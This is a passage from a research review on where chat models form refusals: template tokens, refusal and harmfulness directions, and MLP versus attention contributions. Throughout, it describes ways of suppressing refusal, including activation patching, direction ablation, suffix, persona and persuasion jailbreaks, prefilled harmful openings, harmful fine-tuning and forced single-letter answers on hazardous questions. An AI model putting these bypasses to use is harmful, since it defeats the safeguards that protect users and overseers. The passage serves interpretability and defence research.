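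$$\text{share closed} = \frac{m(\text{harmful, patched}) - m(\text{harmful})}{m(\text{harmless}) - m(\text{harmful})}$$

Suppose the harmful request scores −4, the harmless one scores +6, and the patch raises the harmful request's score to +3. The patch has then closed 70% of the gap.

The researchers first patched both regions together to rank the heads by importance. They then patched one region at a time, starting with the most important heads and adding more. Swapping the template values in a few heads closed much of the gap, while swapping the instruction values made little difference. In most models, patching the template still had a clearly larger effect as they patched more heads.

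This is causal evidence that the final position gets most of its information about harmfulness from the template tokens. But when the researchers swapped the instruction values, they left the template values unchanged, and those already contained information from the harmful request. The experiment therefore compares two routes into the final position and doesn't rule out that the model had already classified the request as harmful at position 21.

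The score is also ambiguous, because the probe learned to distinguish harmful requests, which these models nearly always refuse, from harmless ones, which they answer. A high score could mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that it still does but has stopped preparing a refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

In a second patching experiment, Leong and colleagues copied hidden states from a harmful run into a harmless one, at one layer and one template position at a time. The states with the largest effects mostly came from the middle layers, at template positions before the last. This is consistent with the information being present at the earlier template tokens by the middle of the network and then moving to the final position.

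They also added a quotation mark to the end of "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" and traced the flow again in Gemma 2 2B. The quotation mark had strong effects in the middle layers, much like the template tokens. One pair of prompts can't prove much, but the result suggests that information about harm collects at whatever content-free tokens follow the request.

### Changing only the template during a reply

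Probe scores measure behaviour only indirectly, so Leong and colleagues also tested whether changes at the template affect what a model writes. As the model generates each token of its reply, its attention heads can read the values stored at the template positions. In a chosen share of the heads, they replaced those values with values from a harmless request. They left the user's words and their stored values unchanged. For each model, they tried shares from 10% to 90% and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests.

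The models then complied with many requests they would otherwise have refused. The researchers compared this intervention with three attacks that change only the text of the prompt. On Llama 3 8B, a fixed role-playing prompt succeeded in 0% of cases, repeated rewriting of the request by a second language model in 56.6%, and appending machine-generated strings in 29.6%. The template intervention matched or beat the text attacks on all six models, and did notably better on the two small Llama 3 models.

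Leong and colleagues suggest that a model may look robust against text attacks because it depends more heavily on the template. That is possible, but the comparison is uneven, because someone who can overwrite a model's internal values has far more control than someone who can only type. The result does show that a change at the template alone can turn refusal off, even when the harmful request is still fully visible to the model.

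The replacement values also carry information beyond the harmlessness of the prompt they came from. With the template values swapped, Llama 3 8B answered a request for tips on bullying by opening with "A simple math problem!" and then giving the tips. The opening seems to have come from the harmless prompt that supplied the values, while the rest came from the user's words. This matches the earlier evidence that template tokens carry information about how the reply will start. The intervention may therefore suppress a refusal partly by supplying a different opening, which the model then continues. Taking the values from a different harmful request would help separate these effects. If the model still refused, the loss of refusal in the original experiment would be due to the harmless content of the values and not to the disturbance of swapping them.

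### How attacks change the hidden states at the template

Text attacks don't alter the template tokens, but they can change the hidden states at those tokens. To measure this in Llama 3 8B, Leong and colleagues built a probe for each layer and template position. Each probe used the difference between the average hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. They set the threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores and counted how often a state fell on the harmful side.

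Successful attacks lowered this rate at every template position. They differed most clearly from failed attacks at the last positions, from the word "assistant" to the final blank line. Under a failed attack, the rate there began low, rose sharply in the middle layers and levelled off near the rate for undisguised harmful requests, while under a successful attack it rose only a little. Some attacks therefore seem to disguise a harmful request in the early layers but not in the middle layers.

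Arditi and colleagues had found a similar effect in Qwen 1.8B. They appended a meaningless string, optimised to defeat refusal, to 128 harmful requests. At the final position, activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests. It stayed high when they appended random strings of the same length, so the drop came from the optimised string and not just from extra text between the request and the template. They tested only one optimised string on one small model.

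Both results are correlational evidence about the template's role, because a model that complies will look different just before its reply from one that refuses, wherever it made the decision. The probe readings do agree with the intervention, though, since overwriting template values with harmless ones produces compliance, and successful attacks move the template states in the same direction. Leong and colleagues built a defence on the same probes. They don't claim that every safety-trained model depends on the template in this way.

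### Deleting the template tokens

Zhao and colleagues tested whether three models could still refuse harmful requests without the template tokens that follow the user's message. They took the requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and kept the markers that open the user's turn but deleted everything after the user's last word, so the reply began directly after the instruction. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase.

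| Model | Refused with post-instruction tokens | Refused without them | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% | 14.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% | 37.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% | 16.7 |

All three models refused less often without the template. However, deleting these tokens also leaves the user's turn open, so the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, as Hugging Face's guide warns. Such a continuation contains no refusal phrase and would be counted as compliance. Two examples from Llama 2 show that this can't be the whole explanation. Asked for a tutorial on tricking people, the model wrote a cheerful introduction about magicians, and asked for a fake news article, it wrote a headline and a story. Both read as answers to the user, and the model refused both requests when the template was in place.

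Deleting the end of the prompt also makes it unfamiliar. The model has to start its reply inside the user's text, where chat training never taught it to begin one. This might weaken any habit learned in chat training, not just refusal. To separate the two explanations, one could replace the deleted tokens with a plain-text label such as "Assistant:", which marks the change of speaker without the trained markers. If refusals came back, the deletion would have reduced them mainly by removing the signal that the reply should begin.

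Llama 2 still refused more than four-fifths of the requests when it received no post-instruction tokens. Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that models may not form a refusal signal until they reach those tokens therefore can't be generally true. AdvBench's requests are blunt, which probably makes them easier to refuse from the user's words alone. Refusing a disguised request might depend more on the template.

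The high survival rate seems at odds with the patching results, where the user's words had little influence on the final position. This may be because patching supplies a template with wrong information that overrides the request, whereas with the template deleted, the model can still use the request itself. If so, the template is the usual route for refusal but not the only one. Llama 3 8B seems to depend on the template most of the three models, as it lost more than twice as many refusals as either of the others.

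## Does a model judge harm in the same place where it decides to refuse?

Llama 2 still refused most harmful requests when the end of its template was deleted, so the user's words alone must leave some sign of harm in the hidden states. Zhao and colleagues looked for that sign at the last instruction position, number 21 in the earlier example, and compared that position with the final prompt position in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They concluded that the earlier position mainly represents whether a request is harmful, while the later one represents whether the model will refuse it.

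On ordinary requests, harmfulness and refusal nearly always coincide, so the refusal direction is as ambiguous as Leong and colleagues' probe score. Separating the two requires looking at requests that a model gets wrong.

### Sorting the model's mistakes

A chat model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues found many examples of the first error in Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 categories of unsafe request, including some that models often answer. They took examples of the second from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, and how to "sever" one's employment with a company.

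At each layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average the hidden state $h$ of a mistaken case resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A positive score puts the mistaken case with the refused harmful requests, and a negative score puts it with the answered harmless ones. The two positions gave opposite results in all three models:

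| Mistaken case | At the last instruction position, closer to | At the final prompt position, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | harmful requests | answered requests |
| Harmless request, refused | harmless requests | refused requests |

The result at the final prompt position is unsurprising, because that position must hold some sign of a coming refusal by the last layer. The sign appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The result at the last instruction position is more informative, because the model's eventual behaviour didn't determine the grouping there. The researchers also tested the tokens on either side, but both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in all three models only at the last instruction position.

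The choice of datasets may account for some of the grouping, though. The harmless average included XSTest prompts that the model had answered, so refused XSTest prompts may resemble it partly because the same people wrote both in the same style. Some of the answered harmful requests likewise came from the collections that supplied the harmful average. The grouping is also imperfect. When Zhao and colleagues averaged each request's score over layers in Llama 2, many but not all of the harmful requests that the model answered scored as harmful.

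### A direction for harmfulness

Subtracting one average from the other at the last instruction position gives a **harmfulness direction**:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu_{\text{harmful}}^{\text{last instruction}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}^{\text{last instruction}}$$

In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction averages about 0.1. For comparison, the hidden states of refused requests have an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests −0.14. The two directions are therefore largely distinct, but a low cosine doesn't prove that they represent different concepts, because a model could store one judgment in different forms at different tokens.

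Zhao and colleagues then steered the models while they processed harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made Llama 3 refuse 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. The researchers suggest that models use the harmfulness signal when deciding whether to refuse, but that the signal isn't always enough to cause a refusal.

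Overlap between the harmfulness and refusal directions could also explain this pattern. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the two directions at every layer of newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it peaks around layer 12, close to where harmfulness steering worked best in Llama 3. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. If the older versions are similar, adding the harmfulness direction to Llama 3 also adds a good deal of the refusal direction, while adding it to Qwen2 adds little. If Llama 3 still refused after the harmfulness vector was stripped of the part it shares with the refusal direction, the refusals would come from the harmfulness signal itself.

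### A question that reverses the answers

Both directions can make a model refuse, so we can't tell from refusal rates whether they do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task they call reply inversion, in which a harmful request calls for an agreeable reply and a harmless one for a negative reply. Their paper's main causal claim depends on this task.

1. The prompt states a request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, without asking the model to fulfil it.
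2. A question follows: could this prompt cause harm? The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Without steering, the model should answer "No" for the lights and "Certainly" for a request that is really harmful.
4. The researchers add or subtract one of the directions and count how often the answer changes.

Suppose a vector makes the request look more harmful to the model. The answer about the lights should then change from "No" to "Certainly". If the vector only makes the model more inclined to turn people down, the answer should stay "No". On Qwen2, the results were as follows:

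| Request | Answer without steering | Change to the hidden states | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | add harmfulness direction | moves to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | add refusal direction | mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | No | subtract refusal direction | tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | subtract harmfulness direction | moves to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | subtract refusal direction | stays "Certainly" |

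The clearest result is that the harmfulness direction, which makes models refuse ordinary requests, here makes Qwen2 say "Certainly". The direction therefore can't simply be pushing the model towards negative words. Its effect depends on what the answer means in context, as one would expect if it represents harm. Llama 3 behaves similarly with a differently worded question. In both models, the direction from the last instruction position also has a stronger effect than directions from the neighbouring tokens.

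The evidence about the refusal direction is more ambiguous. Subtracting it from a harmless request should, if anything, make the request look less harmful, yet the answer tends towards "Certainly". The direction evidently affects the kind of word the model says. But it could also carry some information about harm, which would push the answer the opposite way and be hidden by this stronger effect.

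The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to every token, including the question and the template, because adding it to the request alone had only a weak effect. The comparison therefore varies the tokens as well as the direction. A cleaner version would add both directions to the same tokens.

Zhao and colleagues also had to adapt the question to each model, because these small models sometimes responded to the original request instead. They describe their work as an existence proof that harmfulness is separable from refusal in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and say that this separation may not hold in larger ones.

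### What jailbreaks leave intact

If the two signals are separate, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse) could work by lowering either one. Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of jailbreak. Two of them generally lowered the refusal score at the final prompt position: adversarial suffixes, like the optimised string that Arditi and colleagues tested, and templates that wrap the request in a role-play script. With these, the harmfulness score at the last instruction position sometimes stayed high. The third kind, persuasion, rewrites the request with a respectable justification and could lower the harmfulness score as well.

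This difference may be partly due to where the reading is taken. In the paper's persuasion example, the prompt ends with an assurance that the discussion is purely educational, so the last instruction position comes just after a harmless sentence. In the template example, the harmful request comes last. But the suffixes also put text after the request, so distance can't be the whole explanation. Moving the assurance to the beginning of the prompt would show how much its position matters.

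Chua and colleagues found similarly varied effects from three other attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt that assigns the model an unrestricted persona lowered the refusal reading but left the harmfulness reading high. Disguising the request as a programming task lowered both. An automated rewriting attack called PAIR pushed the harmfulness reading below that of benign prompts, much as persuasion did, but the refusal direction stayed active even though the attacks succeeded. The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion that successful attacks suppress refusal before the reply begins. At least for PAIR, the refusal reading didn't predict whether the model would refuse.

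They also averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of each reply and found that the harmfulness signal came back there. It was about as strong under the persona and PAIR attacks as in other harmful replies, and weaker but visible under the programming disguise. A model can therefore represent its own text as harmful while continuing to write it.

Chua and colleagues tried to use this separation by training models to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together, both at the prompt and during the reply. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%. The success rate of the programming disguise fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%, which they attribute to the lack of a harmfulness signal to connect to refusal. Ordinary training on the same examples did slightly better against PAIR, with 4.7% attack success compared with 6.0%, which weakens the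 result as evidence for the separation. The clearer benefit was fewer refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, at 3.5% compared with 23.9% after ordinary training.

### A detector built on the harmfulness signal

A signal that survives some jailbreaks could help catch them. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that computes the harmfulness score at the last instruction position, averages it over all layers and flags the request if the result is positive. It needs 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set the two averages. Running it adds almost no computation, since the model already computes the hidden states it uses before replying.

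They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. Each column uses a different set of test prompts, made up of ones that column's chat model had handled wrongly. Each cell gives Latent Guard's accuracy, then Llama Guard 3's, in per cent.

| Test prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix jailbreaks | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
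| Persuasion jailbreaks | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Template jailbreaks | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless requests, refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful requests, answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

Latent Guard does better in most of these comparisons, by a wide margin on persuasion jailbreaks. It does worse on template jailbreaks of Qwen2, where it catches 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 catches 91.4%. It also does little better than chance on the harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered without any jailbreak. This last result fits poorly with the claim that these models represent requests as harmful even when they fail to refuse them.

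The detector did worse on text unlike its examples. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught 21.5% of sexual content, while Llama Guard 3 caught 92.4%. Given about 50 examples from that category, the Qwen2 version caught 94.1%. On another dataset, ToxicChat, the Llama 2 version caught more unsafe messages than Llama Guard 3, but it also flagged almost two-thirds of the safe ones.

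Zhao and colleagues also trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score barely changed, so the detector would still flag them. At the final prompt position, the difference in hidden states between these newly accepted harmful requests and harmless ones still gave a vector that caused refusals when added. A hidden state at that position can therefore contain a component that promotes refusal even when the model complies.

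### Harm or phrasing?

Latent Guard's failures on unfamiliar text make it unclear whether the harmfulness direction represents harm. Researchers define harm by the collections of prompts they choose, and a classifier can learn how those prompts are written. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with probes on several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were over 98% accurate on the kind of data they were trained on. The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly. Rephrasing the same harmless content restored most of the accuracy, so the probes had relied heavily on the form of the request.

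These probes read the last token at the last layer, so the result doesn't directly refute a direction taken from the last instruction position. But the datasets overlap with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose method could have relied on the same shortcut. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, reports a similar dependence on phrasing in a small Qwen model, where a probe trained on AdvBench gave harmful requests from AdvBench an average score of 0.97 but those from XSTest only 0.49.

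Some evidence suggests that a model can represent harm in a form that doesn't depend on alarming words, even if many probes pick up something cruder. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a test on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model without attention, using harmful and benign XSTest prompts matched for surface features. A probe of surface features scored 0.54 at telling the prompts apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes of the model's internal state scored 0.95 to 0.99 at the best two sites.

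The harmfulness direction may also be a mixture of several narrower ones. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues extracted a separate harmfulness direction for each category of risk. The one for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, while the corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. In the reply-inversion task, subtracting this harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No" for all requests in that category. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them, and subtracting the average over all categories for 52%. This would explain why a detector given a few examples of one kind of harm misses another.

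### Tests of the separation in 2026

Later studies mostly find that the harm and refusal directions differ, but the degree of separation varies. Chua and colleagues repeated the extraction in five model families. At the layers they selected, the directions were most clearly separated within the prompt in Llama and Gemma, and less distinct in Mistral and Qwen. In a multilingual model examined in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harm becomes readable in the middle layers, and the change that accompanies refusal grows in the late layers. The cosine similarity between the two never exceeds 0.10.

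In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate harm recognition by switching off the attention heads most important for refusal before extracting a harm-recognition vector. They added this vector while Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B processed 100 ambiguous prompts, and report that recognition can change without triggering refusal. Their figures support this only for Llama, which classified 42% of the prompts as malicious and refused fewer than a tenth of those. Qwen classified 96% as malicious and refused 94% of those, and Mistral also refused over 90% of the prompts it classified as malicious. Harm recognition and refusal can therefore be distinct signals even if one usually leads to the other. The strength of the link also depends on the experiment, since Zhao and colleagues found the opposite order, with harmfulness steering causing more refusals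 in Llama 3 than in Qwen2.

Comparisons of base and chat models also suggest that recognising harm and refusing are separate. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that probes can already detect harmfulness in base models, while chat models add stronger and more selective updates towards refusal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that the refusal direction in the chat version of OLMo 3 7B had a cosine of only 0.155 with the vector that the same method produced in the base version. If models learn to recognise harm from general text and acquire most of the refusal mechanism later, there is little reason for the two to share a direction.

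Reblitz-Richardson also shows how much these cosines depend on the method. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the harmfulness direction at the instruction token had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later token. When both directions came from the instruction token, a standardised version of the cosine was 0.977. He calls the second result close to tautological, because overlapping sets of prompts defined both directions.

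He repeated the reply-inversion experiment, with mixed results. Adding the harmfulness direction changed 33% of the answers in Qwen 2.5 14B and, at first, 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. When he repeated the Llama test with random vectors of the same length as a control, the harmfulness direction changed none of the answers. The causal evidence for a separate representation of harm is therefore better for the Qwen models than for Llama. The original result on Llama 3 still needs to be tested with the same control.

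## Is refusal computed at the template, or only visible there?

The final prompt position has to produce the first token of a refusal, so finding a refusal signal there doesn't show where the model computed it. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found that 99.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of hazardous technical questions began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other answers. A probe that predicts refusal from the final position may therefore be predicting little more than whether the answer will begin with "I".

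The statement that refusal happens at the template can mean three different things, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| **Readable:** the hidden states there reveal whether the model will refuse. | A probe predicts refusal from those states. |
| **Transmitted:** refusal depends on information that passes through there. | Changing only those states changes whether the model refuses. |
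| **Computed:** the model turns information about the request into a refusal there. | What arrives at the position doesn't yet settle the matter, and a component working at that position makes the difference. |

Probes support the claim that a model's decision to refuse can be read from the template tokens. Leong and colleagues swapped the values stored at those tokens and found evidence that they affect whether the model refuses. Neither result establishes that the model computes the decision at the template, because it may finish the decision at the user's last word and then copy it to the template tokens.

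Researchers can test the third claim by looking at what each part of a layer contributes. Each layer contains a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Unlike attention, the MLP works on one position at a time, so anything it adds at position 26 is computed there.

### What attention and MLPs contribute before the reply

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* separates these contributions at the last position before the reply. It covers 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes to tell harmful from harmless requests using only what attention or an MLP had added at one layer. To measure refusal, they ran each hidden state through the model's output step as if the network ended there, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score $z$. They then compared words that begin refusals with words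 that begin compliant answers:

$$E(h) = \log \sum_{r \,\in\, \text{refusal words}} e^{z_r(h)} \;-\; \log \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{compliance words}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

If $E$ is −2 before an MLP and +1 after it, the MLP has added 3 units of evidence for refusal. The researchers averaged these changes over harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones, so a general preference for refusal words would cancel out.

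Averaged over layers, attention's contributions separated harmful from harmless requests better than the MLPs' did in all 36 models, with the largest gap in the early layers. The MLPs added more refusal evidence than attention did in all 18 chat models. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contributions in the base models and 64% in the chat models.

This late concentration may partly reflect the measure. Hidden states in early and middle layers aren't yet in the form that the output step normally decodes, and $E$ detects refusal only once it makes particular words more likely. The middle layers could determine that the model will refuse, and the later layers could determine the wording.

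The researchers also ran a model on a harmless request while replacing attention's contributions in several layers with those from a matched harmful request. They then repeated the swap while restoring the MLPs' original contributions in some later layers. They made all changes at the single position before the reply. The table gives the number of refusals among 100 harmless requests, with reasoning switched off in the models that have it.

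| Model | No change | Attention swapped | Attention swapped, later MLPs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, information brought in by attention caused refusals, and most of those refusals depended on later MLPs at the same position. Restoring attention in the same later layers was much less effective than restoring the MLPs. In a separate test on these three models, restoring attention removed at most 19% of the swap's effect on $E$, while restoring the MLPs removed 27% to 83%. The exact choice of MLP layers mattered less in some models than in others. When Gemma processed harmless requests, restoring a random set of later MLPs removed 74% of the effect, compared with 82% for the selected set.

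This is the best evidence so far that some of the computation behind refusal happens at the final prompt position. But the swap brings in everything that attention collected from the harmful prompt, which could include a decision to refuse made at an earlier token. The MLPs might then only convert that decision into output. Swapping in attention contributions from harmful requests that the model answers could test this. If these also caused refusals, the MLPs at the final position would be doing more than expressing a decision made elsewhere. Repeating the experiment at the user's last word and the earlier template tokens would show whether the final position is special.

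### Which weights carry refusal

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for refusal in a model's weights instead of its hidden states. They used two pairs of models. In each pair, they copied some weights from a safety-trained model into a model with the same architecture but no safety training. The first pair was the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its safety-trained version, RealSafe-R1-7B. The second was the Llama 3.1 8B base model and a safety-trained Llama. They tested the hybrids on prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered.

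In the Qwen-based pair, the hybrid with all the MLP weights copied in refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts, while the hybrid with all the attention weights copied in refused only 8. In each of six smaller comparisons, covering both pairs and three benchmarks, the MLP hybrid refused at least 2.7 times as many prompts as the attention hybrid. The MLP hybrid also refused more harmless prompts. Of 100 that RealSafe wrongly refused, the MLP hybrid refused 33 and the attention hybrid refused 2.

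MLPs also hold about four times as many parameters as attention in Llama 3.1 8B, so the MLP transplant copies far more of the safety-trained model's weights. Copying equal numbers of weights would be a fairer comparison. Still, the gap in the Qwen-based result is large enough that parameter count alone seems unlikely to explain it.

Zong and colleagues searched for the depth by dividing the MLPs into blocks of four layers and adding the most useful remaining block at each step. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six runs, but the margins were often small or zero. On one benchmark, no single block made the Llama hybrid refuse anything, so the search broke the tie by counting other safe answers. On the larger Qwen test, layers 8 to 11 alone produced 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 alone produced 11. When the researchers copied half the network at a time, including attention, the second half transferred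 44 refusals in the Qwen-based pair and the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11, transferred 24.

The blocks also interact. In the Qwen-based pair, six blocks produced 64 refusals on the larger test, and adding the seventh reduced the number to 61. A block's usefulness therefore depends on which others are already in place, so layers 8 to 11 are not a self-contained refusal module.

Zong and colleagues say their experiments show where safety information is stored, not how the model computes with it. The results also can't single out the template, because the same MLP weights process every token, including the user's words and the reply. Their emphasis on middle layers is compatible with the late MLP activity just before the reply. Safety training may change both how middle layers process a request and how late layers express the result, but neither experiment tests whether the two are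 connected.

### When the answer has to be a single letter

If the hidden states at the template tokens only encoded a judgment of the user's question, they should be much the same whatever form the answer takes. Epifantsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question twice, once with its four options and an instruction to output only a letter, and once as an open question. The models refused some of the open questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. They chose the right letter about as often for questions they refused in open form as for the rest.

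Llama's shift from refusing to answering came from the demand for a bare letter, not from the answer options. The experiment used 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly with a letter. Every prompt showed the options, and only the instructions varied. When the instructions only described the task as multiple choice, the probability that the reply would begin with "I" stayed between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding a demand for a bare letter reduced it to about 0.05, and the demand worked equally well in the system message and the user's message.

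Part of this is unsurprising, since a reply that has to be one letter from A to D can't begin with "I cannot". The end-of-turn marker, position 22 in the earlier example, is more informative because it comes four tokens before the model has to choose its first word. At that marker, in layer 11 of Llama, the hidden states for usually refused questions had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in the open form, but below 0.04 in the multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Even this early, the refusal signal seems to depend on the kind of reply the prompt calls for. However, the two versions also had different system messages and endings, so wording may account for some of the difference. In Qwen, the cosines were near zero in both forms.

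The model may also be treating the two versions as different requests, because a letter reveals much less than an explanation. Measuring activation along the harmfulness direction in both versions would help clarify this. If activation stayed high when the model had to give a letter, the instruction would be affecting refusal without hiding the harm.

Epifantsev and colleagues propose that choosing a letter is a fast process that suppresses the slower build-up of refusal. When they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. However, the ten heads are in layers 24 to 31, and the correct letter had already become likely by layers 15 to 18, so the intervention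 comes too late to test what happens when the correct letter first becomes likely. Refusal also did not return in Qwen. The effect of the instruction is therefore much better supported than the proposed mechanism.

### How final is the choice once the reply starts?

A refusal signal at the template matters most if the first few words determine the rest of the reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed that this was largely true of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They gave the base versions, which had no safety training, 330 harmful instructions and judged 68.6% of Llama's replies and 85.4% of Gemma's to be harmful. When they started the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Training on ordinary text was enough for the base models to continue a refusal once it had begun.

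Safety training can therefore achieve a lot by making a few opening words more likely. To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of the chat and base models along harmful answers written by another model. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later. The chat models' safety also depended on those tokens. Filling in more of the harmful answer for them raised the rate of harmful continuations from near zero to over 50%.

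Further training could undo the refusals just as easily. Two training steps on 100 examples of harmful compliance raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4%, and six steps raised it to 87.9%. The predictions for the first tokens again changed the most.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example replies don't usually begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. When the model instead learns from scores on its own replies, it soon starts with a refusal nearly every time, so training rarely penalises it for what it would write after a harmful opening. To address this, they trained models on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the models more resistant to such attacks. Chua and colleagues' 2026 training method also acts during the reply and has a similar aim.

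These results help explain why the final prompt position looks so important in models from 2023 and 2024. The model picks the first word of its response there, and much of the rest follows from ordinary language modelling. The results also show that training can teach a model to change course after it has started responding. In a reasoning model, the first words after the user's message are part of its reasoning, not its answer.

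### When reasoning comes between the prompt and the answer

In a reasoning model, refusal might show up in the template tokens between the user's message and the reasoning, or in the marker that closes the reasoning before the answer begins. The model may also decide whether to refuse during the reasoning itself.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how much a model's reasoning text determines whether it refuses. They gave four open-weight models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt, they generated five reasoning texts, and for each of those, five answers, which they scored from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the reasoning determines the answer, scores can vary across a prompt's 25 answers but not among the five that share a reasoning text. In all four models, scores varied less among answers that shared a reasoning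 text than across all answers to the same prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation among answers with the same reasoning was only 0.003.

The researchers then selected 32 prompts for which different reasoning led to different outcomes, and resampled the rest of the text after each sentence. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. One prompt asked for instructions on identity theft and stolen credit cards. When the first sentence of the reasoning included "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", all 15 continuations ended in refusal. When it began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average compliance score was 0.98. The same openings had similar effects in a Qwen-based model distilled from the same DeepSeek model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually over the course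 of the reasoning.

For prompts like these, the template after the user's message can't have determined whether the model refuses. The hidden states there are identical in every sample, yet some samples end in refusal and others in compliance. But Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these prompts because their outcomes vary. When a model refuses a request every time, the refusal may be determined before the reasoning starts, or different chains of reasoning may all lead to it.

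Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted a refusal direction either from the template tokens before the reasoning or from the reasoning text. Removing it increased compliance with harmful requests in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than Arditi and colleagues had found in models without reasoning, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* reports that in six Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 models, the MLPs added little refusal evidence a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but their combined contribution jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the answer. The measure counts words that begin a refusal, which the model has no reason to write in the middle of its reasoning, so the jump may only show that such a word is about to appear.

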